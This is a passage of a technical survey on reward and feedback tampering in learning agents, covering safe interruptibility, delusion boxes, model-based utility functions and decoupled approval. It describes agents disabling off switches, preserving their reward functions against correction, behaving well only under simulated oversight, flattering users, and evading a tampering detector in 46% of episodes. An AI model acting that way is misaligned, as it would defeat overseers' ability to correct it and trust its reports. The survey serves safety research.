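If a supervisor always stops the robot in a certain corridor, the next action A′ is "stop", and Sarsa learns that the corridor is worth little. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action available in the corridor, even if the supervisor never lets the robot take it. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the values for a world without overrides, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

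An earlier explanation for the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa was that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. Their "Virtual Sarsa" is on-policy, but it learns the same values as Q-learning because it draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action actually taken. Orseau and Armstrong had already made Sarsa safely interruptible with the same change.

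Langlois and Everitt then trained the algorithms in two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. The algorithms included an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

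| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa in its usual form | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one of the two right. The algorithms that ignored the off switch also ignored the damage from the whisky.

Everitt and colleagues infer that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and that off-policy agents such as Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. This is an extrapolation, since no agent's reward function changed in these experiments. The inference also covers only how an agent treats its later actions. Q-learning trained in the ordinary way on observed reward is still a standard agent, and could learn that stepping on a weight tile increases its observed reward.

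### What it costs to ignore changes

A TI-ignoring agent plans on an assumption that may be false, and it will not protect its reward function from accidents. If the shortest way to a rock led across a weight tile, the agent would walk across it and damage its reward function, much as a Q-learning agent drinks the whisky. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

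Langlois and Everitt found a way to partly avoid this choice. If the designer records the action the agent chose and treats the drunken stumbling that follows as part of the environment, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. But the designer has to decide in advance which disturbances are accidents and which are corrections, and the method works only for disturbances that depend on the action chosen in the current state.

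A TI-ignoring agent also doesn't prepare for a correction that it could foresee. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process shortly before the user changes the reward function to stop rewarding diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent starts the process anyway. It tolerates correction, but it doesn't avoid irreversible steps that the user may later regret, and it has no incentive to repair a broken channel for corrections. Orseau and Armstrong found a similar limit with scheduled shutdowns. A robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. should put its work in order first, and they thought that getting it to do so might need a completely different solution.

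Ignoring oversight can also have an advantage, because it can make a flaw in the reward function obvious. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited such a flaw. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited it in both, so the supervisor caught it every time and it earned much less.

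### What this does to the first premise

The first premise of the argument for a separate category is that a change in the agent's design removes the incentive to tamper without changing the reward function. Having the agent judge futures by its present reward function is not enough. In a TI-considering agent, this removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function but creates an incentive to preserve it, even when the user is trying to correct it.

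Removing both incentives also requires changing what the agent assumes about its own later actions. This second change, like the first, leaves the reward function as it was, so the premise still holds for TI-ignoring agents whose reward function is private and state-based.

This removes the incentive without requiring the agent to believe that its reward function will stay the same, so there is no false belief for a more capable agent to see through. The agent can predict the correction accurately and still choose the action that would be best if no correction were coming, because its design maximizes the result in that hypothetical case. Greater intelligence would help it find that action but wouldn't give it a reason to maximize something else. The drawback is that the agent acts as if the correction were not coming. Uninfluenceable learning is an attempt to avoid this by letting an agent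 plan for corrections without resisting them.

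## Rewarding what the agent believes about the world: model-based utility functions

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. Suppose a robot has to bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward function counts the diamonds in the latest camera image. The robot could tape pictures of diamonds over the lens. Having the robot judge that future with its present reward function doesn't help, because the function would count the pictures as diamonds.

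Everitt and colleagues model this by separating the state of the world from what the camera shows of it. Let Sₜ be the state at time t, and let Φₜ describe how the image depends on the facts that matter for the task. The image is then Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Φₜ), and taping a picture over the lens changes Φₜ. At step k, a current-reward agent that scores images maximizes the sum of R(Oₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ denotes the current reward parameters. The agent can still change Φₜ, so the path A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂ remains in the diagram.

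The agent needs a model of the world if it is to hold Φ fixed as well and score each future by the image that a clean lens would give. It can run the reward function on any image, because that function takes a string of bits. But the function O takes a state of the world, which the agent can't inspect directly.

The robot also has its own reason not to tamper if it steers by the same camera the reward function uses, because taping over it would make the robot worse at everything else it does. This reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, because the robot can then cover that one and still see where it is going.

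### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this kind of tampering abstractly with a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a program for the box. The box applies the program to the true observation and passes the result to the agent. At first, the box passes observations on unchanged.

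Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box. They considered four idealized learners that differ in what they maximize. All four are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. Most of the results rest on informal arguments rather than full proofs.

The reinforcement learning agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. It can program the box to make this reward always 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than p per step, and not using it is worth less than p·r + (1 − p). So the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds, which Ring and Orseau assume the agent can reach by exploring.

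The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. The box can show the agent the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If one fake observation replaces six steps of real work, the box is worth using as long as its chance of working is just over 1/32.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility when its observations rule out more hypotheses about the world. It learns little from a box running a program it wrote itself, and Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently.

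The reinforcement learner only needs to fake its reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact. This matters when something in the world can overwrite the agent's code, because once the reward is fixed at the maximum, only losing its code can lower it. Ring and Orseau argue from a simplified case that an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box can behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival.

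They also note that the Gödel machine would not keep an agent away from the box, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent pursues knowledge regardless of what its designers wanted it to do, so this proposal avoids the problem more than it solves it.

Programmers have since built small delusion boxes. In the tomato-watering task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent gets reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. When the agent steps onto a bucket tile, it puts a bucket over its head and all the plants look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the same task. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, one tile lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶.

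### Rewarding a whole history

The robot can't cover its lens without taking an action, so a full record of its actions and images would contain evidence of the tampering. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that a tamper-proof reward function can exist. Suppose some deterministic policy, which fixes one action for every possible history, reliably does the task. A designer could write a history-based reward function, which takes the whole history as input, and make it give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. The agent would lose its reward as soon as it reached for the tape. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, such a function could reward an agent only if it takes one step up, one step to the right, and then stops.

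This is impractical, because a designer who already had the policy could install it. A useful reward function identifies when the task is done and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to do it. The condition isn't entirely trivial either, because in a random or unfamiliar world, a policy that reliably does the task will usually need observations that carry some information about it.

History-based rewards don't generally prevent reward-function tampering, because once the agent has installed a new reward function, the old one can no longer reduce the agent's reward. To prevent this tampering, the agent would also have to evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, a design that can be combined with history-based rewards.

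### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, found a more practical use for the history. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner and goal-seeker compute utility from observations alone. Hibbard's agent computes it in two steps:

1. It infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations. The model is the program q that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the history h, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs.
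2. It computes utility from the model. The program has internal states, which can represent things the agent isn't observing. If z is a possible history of those states, the utility of h is u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over every z.

The second step averages over possible states of the world, weighted by their probability under the model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are happy, without seeing them.

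In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a hidden true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then gets a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value, and 0 otherwise. A display normally shows the variable, but the agent can make it show anything.

The agent can learn by experiment that the display and the variable are different. If it overrides the display for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the display must have stored it. The agent's model therefore has to include both the display and the variable, and its utility function refers to the variable.

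With the display working normally, the agent predicts the variable correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent doesn't override the display permanently, because it would then have to guess every time and would average 0.5.

However, it could override the display for part of each cycle without losing anything, because one look at each new value is enough for the next three steps. It would also gain nothing. In Hibbard's other example, the world has a 1% chance at each step of departing from its usual sequence, so even one step of self-delusion makes the agent's later estimates slightly worse.

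The agent keeps observing because accurate estimates help it choose better actions. In a deterministic world, this reason would disappear once the agent had learned an accurate model. Hibbard argues that our universe is random enough for observation to stay useful. He acknowledges that he relies on examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

An agent might still rewrite its utility function so that delusion becomes attractive. Hibbard's result on self-modification rules this out under three assumptions:

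- It discounts the future at a constant rate.
- The environment can neither read nor write its program.
- It changes its program only for a strict improvement.

The present program already picks the most valuable option in every situation, and those options include changing the program, so no other program can do better. If another program would do equally well, the third assumption means the agent keeps the present one. The result isn't specific to model-based utility functions, so an agent that values faked observations would be just as reluctant to change its program.

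### The taped lens, scored twice

Suppose the robot's goal area starts empty, there is one real diamond, and only the final step counts. Two taped pictures fill the camera's view. Once delivered, the diamond has a 10% chance of rolling away, and the robot will push it back if it sees this happen.

| Plan | Diamonds in the final image | Diamonds the robot expects to be in the goal area |
|---|---|---|
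| Deliver the diamond and keep the lens clear | 1 | 1 |
| Tape two pictures over the lens and leave the diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Deliver the diamond, then tape two pictures over the lens | 2 | 0.9 |

Both plans that use the tape beat the honest plan 2 to 1 when scored on images. The honest plan scores highest when the plans are scored on beliefs, even though the robot knows that the tape would produce an image of two diamonds.

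That image doesn't raise the agent's belief that the goal area holds a diamond, because after taping the lens the agent would receive the same image whether or not a diamond was there. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely either way doesn't change the probabilities.

The robot prefers a clear lens here only because it can use what it sees. If the diamond couldn't roll away, the first and third plans would tie at 1. As with current-reward agents, the design removes the gain from tampering without adding a penalty.

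### When the predictive model changes

A computer stores beliefs as numbers whose meaning depends on the predictive model that produced them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in the first of two states. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the belief-based reward function returns the first number, switching from one model to the other would make the agent start working towards the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed.

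This brings back time-inconsistency. The change of model may come from tampering, but it may also come from ordinary further training.

Let Mₜ be the predictive model and Bₜ the belief state at time t. A TI-considering agent may have a reason to preserve its model, through the path A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃. The agent could therefore resist further training. It could also keep its objective intact by changing the reward function to match each change in the model.

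*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a closely related conflict. A model learned from limited experience is an approximation, and so is a utility function computed from it. The agent should therefore update both as it learns more. But it may calculate that the outcome would score higher under its current, approximate utility function if it deleted the updates from its program.

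The TI-ignoring version plans as if its present predictive model would choose all its later actions. Its designer must also make it plan as if its later self won't treat new predictive models as evidence about the world. No path then leads from M₂ to a reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this agent has no incentive to influence its future model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

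This design can be combined with current-reward evaluation. At step k, the agent then maximizes the expected sum of R(Bₜ; Θₖ), using its current model Mₖ to compute the beliefs Bₜ.

The result protects the predictive model but not the camera. Tape on the camera changes the image, which affects the agent's belief, so the path A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → B₂ → R₂ remains. The diagram therefore rules out an incentive for reward-function tampering but can't rule out one for input tampering. The incentive for input tampering goes away only if the agent's beliefs correctly account for the tape and the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

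### Interpreting the agent's beliefs

Hibbard's utility functions begin as specifications, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". Some procedure then has to find John Smith and his health in the model that the agent has learned. If the procedure finds no match, the agent may fail or have to keep learning. A wrong match is more dangerous, because the agent can then game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

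Everitt and colleagues point out that a TI-ignoring agent at least doesn't tamper with its predictive model, so the relation between the world and its beliefs stays stable and someone could in principle learn to interpret it. Interpretation may be hard with learned models. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (*Spoofing the Latent State*, 2026) altered the goal image given to a planner that uses a learned world model. By changing each pixel by at most 4/255, too little for a person to notice, they could make the planner push a block towards a false target. Random noise twice as large was harmless.

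That experiment differs from tampering in that an outside attacker altered the goal, whereas a tampering agent would alter its own inputs. But the result shows that two images that look the same to a person can produce very different states inside a learned model. A reward function that takes those states as input could go wrong in the same way.

A designer who can't interpret the model may fall back on rewarding sensor readings, which are easy to find in it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a paperclip reward defined this way so that it can work with a mostly opaque world model. The agent then maximizes the numbers in its input registers, and it can do this by writing high numbers there directly. The paper adds a safety interlock that stops the agent if its planned utility exceeds a set maximum.

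Using a model helps only if the utility function refers to the right things in it. Sensors and registers are part of the world, so a utility function can refer to the state of the world and still reward false readings. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formal version of Hibbard's argument, but also constructs an agent that deludes itself even though its utility function is state-based.

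This weakens the first premise of the argument for a separate category, which is that the reward function stays the same. The robot's old reward function counted diamonds in an image, so somebody has to write or train a new one that counts them in a belief state. The new function expresses the same goal, but it can be wrong in new ways.

The beliefs also have to contain the information relevant to the task. A belief state summarizes the agent's past actions and observations, so it can't contain anything they don't reveal. If the agent trains its model only to predict future observations, nothing in the training makes the model keep track of the task unless some possible future observation would show how the task is going.

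The gridworld with fake diamonds meets this condition. The agent starts with a clear view, and if it tries to add a fifth fake object, all the fakes disappear and the view clears again. A model must track the real diamonds to predict what the agent would see then. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, a model could predict every image perfectly while representing only the fakes.

A designer can encourage the agent to keep the evidence available by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is done. This works only if the agent can produce such evidence.

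### The easy and the hard problem

Abram Demski divides the delusion-box problem into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part concerns boxes that the agent's model represents correctly, which a model-based reward handles. When planning, the agent expects no benefit from entering the box. If it enters by accident, it gets no reward for what it sees there, as long as it knows it is in the box.

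The hard part is that no agent has a perfect model of the world. There may be "generalized delusion boxes", situations that the model wrongly classifies as success. Suppose the robot's model doesn't distinguish diamonds from well-cut glass. If glass were easier to find, the robot would fill the goal area with glass and believe it had done its job, even though nobody had tampered with the camera or the reward function.

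In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) responds to worries about inaccurate models by arguing that they cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true, but it treats model errors as accidents, whereas an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted score is more likely to choose plans whose scores the model overestimates.

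Recent theory partly supports the worry. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the real world. It proves that, on large sets of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equally good. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will choose a misranked policy, or how much it would lose if it did. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds.

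It also proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, with an accurate model and a faulty reward function. So when a belief-based agent is deceived by a delusion box that its model leaves out, the failure has the same form as optimizing a bad proxy. Changing the agent's objective from observations to beliefs can't prevent this failure, because the mistake is in the beliefs.

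## Decoupled approval: learning from feedback on actions not taken

The current-reward and belief-based designs change how an agent scores the futures it predicts, but many agents learn by trial and error instead. If an action corrupts its own feedback, the corrupted score makes the agent more likely to repeat that action.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed an agent that learns from a supervisor's opinion of an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes. Tampering can still inflate the feedback, but the inflated score no longer reinforces tampering specifically.

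### A decision process with corruptible feedback

An ordinary Markov decision process has no place for corrupted feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, added a place for it and called the result a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. One step in it goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k to its supervisor.
2. The supervisor answers with the true feedback δ(s, k).
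3. The action moves the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function. This may differ from the true feedback.

The corruption depends on s′ because the action may change the world before the feedback reaches the agent. For example, the agent may mislead the supervisor or break the device that carries the answer.

The model still contains a true reward function, but it is used only to measure how well the agent has done, and the agent never sees it. The designer chooses what the agent asks the supervisor and what the answer represents, such as a reward, a demonstration or an opinion. If the agent always asks about the action it is taking and the supervisor answers with the true reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning with a corruptible reward.

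A single corruption function can cover both a garbled message and a lasting change in the supervisor. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering with the function that computes feedback is the same as corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same numbers. The model assumes that the supervisor sees the current state and the query correctly, so it would need an extension to cover false inputs to the supervisor.

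### Approval of single actions

Decoupled approval uses the supervisor's approval of an action, δ(s, a), as feedback. If the supervisor prefers action a₁ to a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂). The supervisor is supposed to account for each action's long-term consequences so that the agent doesn't have to. The agent optimizes myopically, meaning it seeks the highest approval for its present action and gives no weight to later feedback.

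Paul Christiano proposed such approval-directed agents in 2014. One argument for them, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, is that an overseer judging outcomes directly might need to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which is unnecessary for the agents people will build soon.

Myopia already gives some protection. An agent that maximizes only the feedback on its current action has no incentive to cross a room to tamper with its feedback device, because its feedback would rise only after it got there. But if it is already next to the device, it can gain by tampering immediately.

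The supervisor could prevent this by scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out, so that the action can't corrupt its own score. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a protocol that needs a person less often. One system proposes an action, and another may challenge it. If it does, a human scores the proposal, and the first system proposes something else instead of carrying out the scored action. Decoupled approval also separates the scored action from the one taken, but the agent can keep acting while the supervisor scores.

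### The algorithm

A policy gives each possible action a probability. Let π(k | s) be the probability of action k in state s, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities, such as the weights of a neural network. At each step, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval does the following:

1. It draws an action a from the policy, and the agent takes it.
2. It draws a query k from the same policy, independently of a, and asks the supervisor about k.
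3. It receives the feedback d, which a may have corrupted.
4. It updates the policy: θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move θ to make k more likely. Higher feedback moves θ further in that direction. The only change needed to turn this into ordinary approval learning is to set k = a, so that the algorithm always requests feedback on the action taken.

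### Working against tampering

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor gives working an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives on that step. Under ordinary approval learning, the agent receives 1 for working and 0 + 10 = 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Under decoupled approval, there are four combinations of action and query. If the policy gives working and tampering equal probability, all four are equally likely.

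| Action taken | Query | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 |

Queries about working now bring an average of (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and queries about tampering bring (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Let p be the probability that the agent tampers. Corruption adds 10p on average to both kinds of query, so working scores 1 + 10p and tampering scores 10p. Working therefore scores 1 more than tampering however often the agent tampers and however large the corruption is.

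The effect on the update is easy to calculate. Let z be the one number that controls the policy, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that raising z makes tampering more likely. For a step size of 1, the average change in z is

- p(1 − p) × (10 − 1) = 9p(1 − p) for ordinary approval learning, and
- p(1 − p) × (10p − (1 + 10p)) = −p(1 − p) for decoupled approval.

At p = 0.5, ordinary approval learning raises z by 2.25, while decoupled approval lowers it by 0.25, the same average change as with no corruption.

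### Why the corruption cancels

The cancellation holds for any number of actions if the corruption adds an amount c(s′) that depends on the new state but not on the query. Uesato and colleagues call this an additive query-independent corruption. The feedback is then d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), and the proof takes three steps.

First, split the average update into two parts, leaving out the step size:

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)].

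The first part is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval, so it remains to show that the second part is zero.

Second, the algorithm drew the action a and the query k independently, and the new state s′ depends on a and not on k. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

Third, calculate the last factor. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so

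E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all queries k. The probabilities always add up to 1, so making some queries more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. A bonus that all queries share can't favour any of them.

Ordinary approval learning fails at the second step because k and a are the same action, so knowing the query gives us information about the corruption.

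The result holds for the average update, so a single update can still move the policy in the wrong direction. A large corruption also makes training noisier. The proof doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy, which is hard to guarantee even with uncorrupted feedback.

Drawing the query separately is not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also built a Q-learning version, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated approval. When tampering has the higher estimate, the agent mostly tampers and asks about tampering, so those queries return the extra 10. When working has the higher estimate, the agent mostly works and asks about working, and there is no extra 10. Over training, the corruption therefore raises the estimate for tampering more than the estimate for working, even though the two draws are independent at every step.

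A correction fixes this by making an update larger when its query was less likely. They proved that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. They also ran each algorithm 100 times on the working-or-tampering example, from random starting estimates. With the correction, working had the higher estimate for more than 80% of the steps in 98% of runs. The same was true in 15% of runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval Q-learning.

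A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. A run counted as a success if the agent earned at least 80% of the supervisor's own return. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in all of the worlds, and the ordinary policy-gradient agent succeeded in 35%.

### Actions that raise only their own score

The proof fails if the corruption favours some queries over others. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it can raise the feedback specifically for queries about itself. For example, an assistant might flatter its user into believing that flattery is helpful.

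Suppose tampering now adds 10 only to the feedback on queries about tampering. A query about working always returns 1. A query about tampering returns 10 if the agent is tampering at that moment and 0 if it isn't, so it averages 10p, where p is the probability that the agent is tampering. Tampering therefore gets more feedback than working on average once p is greater than 0.1.

| Probability of tampering, p | Average feedback on working | Average feedback on tampering |
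|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Training makes tampering rarer below the threshold and more common above it. As tampering becomes more common, its average feedback rises further. An agent that starts by tampering half the time will therefore learn to tamper all the time, whereas one that starts at 5% will probably learn to work. Decoupling still helps, because ordinary approval learning would favour tampering at any starting point. But the protection depends on the agent rarely tampering to begin with, and a larger corruption lowers the threshold. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, training would favour it as soon as p exceeded 0.001.

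A lasting corruption of this kind is worse, because a single act of tampering could add 10 to the feedback on every later query about tampering, whatever the agent was doing at the time.

Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that weaker guarantees would hold if self-aggrandizing actions were unlikely enough at each step, but didn't prove it.

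### Learning is impossible under arbitrary corruption

Some assumption about corruption is unavoidable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents that learn from observed rewards between 0 and 1. They measured regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows how its world works. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret possible.

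The proof pairs each world with one in which the true rewards are reversed. Suppose a house robot observes a reward of 1 when it stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. In the first world, both numbers are correct. In the second, the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 1, but corruption reverses both numbers. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does for t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. It therefore gets t/2 or less in at least one of them, while a robot that knew the true rewards would get t.

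A more intelligent agent would do no better, because nothing in its observations distinguishes the two worlds. Decoupling alone doesn't help either, since the corruption could distort all feedback consistently.

The same 2017 paper introduced decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent can be in one state and learn about the reward of another. In the ordinary set-up, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a corrupt state reports a high reward for itself, the agent has no other report to check it against. The paper showed that if at most q states give corrupt reports, a decoupled agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than 2q states, by taking a majority vote. With q = 1, three reports are enough, because at least two of them are correct. One report is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe.

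The majority vote tolerates any form of corruption, self-aggrandizing or not, as long as it affects few states, while decoupled approval can handle corruption in every state if it is the same for every query. With either method, the designer has to know something about corruption that the agent couldn't have found out from the feedback alone.

### The Unlock Door experiment

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. REALab has no secure channel for feedback. It stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings as well.

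In the Unlock Door task, the agent has limited time to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first, then stand on a sensor that opens the door.

A neural network trained on the task with secure rewards stood in for the human supervisor and approved of actions that served the task. It had no information about tampering, so any reduction in tampering had to come from the training method rather than the supervisor's disapproval. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10, whether or not the agent benefited. The figures are averages over two training runs.

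| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

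The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from the switch to approval, before any decoupling. Ordinary approval agents gathered apples as intended until their route brought them close to a block, and then they moved it. Decoupling reduced tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points, much more than the variation between runs, which was under 3% for these agents. The policy-gradient agent's return also rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but that gain is too small to distinguish clearly from the variation between runs.

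How much myopia reduces tampering depends on the task. In Unlock Door, an agent needs several steps to reach a block. But if a single action were an instruction such as "improve my ratings", it could start a sequence of tampering, and a myopic agent would have a reason to choose it. In another task, Seek-Avoid, the simulated supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 3% or fewer.

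The blocks also test the theory's weak point only mildly. Kumar and colleagues list among REALab's limitations that its two-block devices can permanently shift all feedback but can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. The experiment therefore couldn't include lasting, self-aggrandizing corruption.

### A detector that failed as a penalty

The detector agent tampered in more episodes than the standard agent, although the difference is within the large variation between standard runs. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering from labelled examples. It detected every episode with tampering by a standard agent not included in its training data. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded a half. The agent trained on this combined reward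 tampered in 46% of episodes without setting off the detector.

In the successful check, the detector had to recognize the behaviour of an agent that had no reason to hide anything. The failed penalty made the detector's output part of the reward, and so a proxy for the absence of tampering. Training then favoured behaviour that scored well on that proxy while keeping the benefits of tampering, so the agent could gain a lot of reward from any gap in what the detector had learned.

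The penalty left the incentive to tamper in place and was meant to outweigh it. Decoupled approval needs no list of what counts as tampering, so the agent has no omissions to exploit. The two can still be combined, so that the penalty discourages the tampering a detector recognizes and decoupling keeps the rest from being rewarded. Uesato and colleagues also suggest using a detector to decide whether to release an agent, instead of training the agent against the detector.

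### Where accurate approval comes from

Decoupled approval also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate, meaning that taking the most approved action at every step leads to the best long-term result. This was true in the experiment because the supervisor had already learned the task from secure rewards. A designer who needs decoupled approval wouldn't have such rewards.

A human supervisor would find the job harder, because they would have to judge actions the agent didn't take without seeing what those actions would have led to. They would also have to give these judgments very often, since the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. Other researchers had taught agents simple games with under 15 minutes of human feedback, but without decoupling.

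Decoupling preserves any errors in the supervisor's approval. If the supervisor mistakenly gives a flashy shortcut an approval of 2 and careful work an approval of 1, the corruption still cancels, and the agent learns to take the shortcut.

The approval also mustn't depend too closely on results. *MONA* (2025), which trains agents on a similar kind of approval, points out that an overseer who watches a whole episode and scores actions by the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to compare ways of constructing approval.

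### Later versions

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) connected decoupling to language model training by describing decoupled approval as a "particularly pure version" of process-based feedback. Process-based feedback judges each step toward a result, while outcome-based feedback judges only the result, such as a final answer. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by making them easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the rating of the action that caused it.

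The paper's experiments didn't test this, since school mathematics problems offer little to tamper with. They did show that feedback on results alone can reward bad reasoning. When a model was trained only on final answers, 12.4% of its correct solutions contained faulty reasoning steps, compared with 3.5% for a model whose training covered the steps.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) protects the feedback by timing instead of separate sampling. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, much as in the scheme where a person scores every proposal. The reward is based on the agent's own prediction of how well the action would serve its original goal if it could refuse all changes to that goal without penalty. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting changes, which makes it prefer to accept them. Because the agent is myopic and the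 reward has already arrived, rewriting the goal can't raise the reward for the action that rewrites it. Hudson proved that this holds even if the agent has mislearned its goal and values the reward itself.

Hudson also showed that, when an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, a goal can be this robust only if it scores the chosen action without regard to what happens next. Any foresight must therefore come from the person or system that supplies the score.

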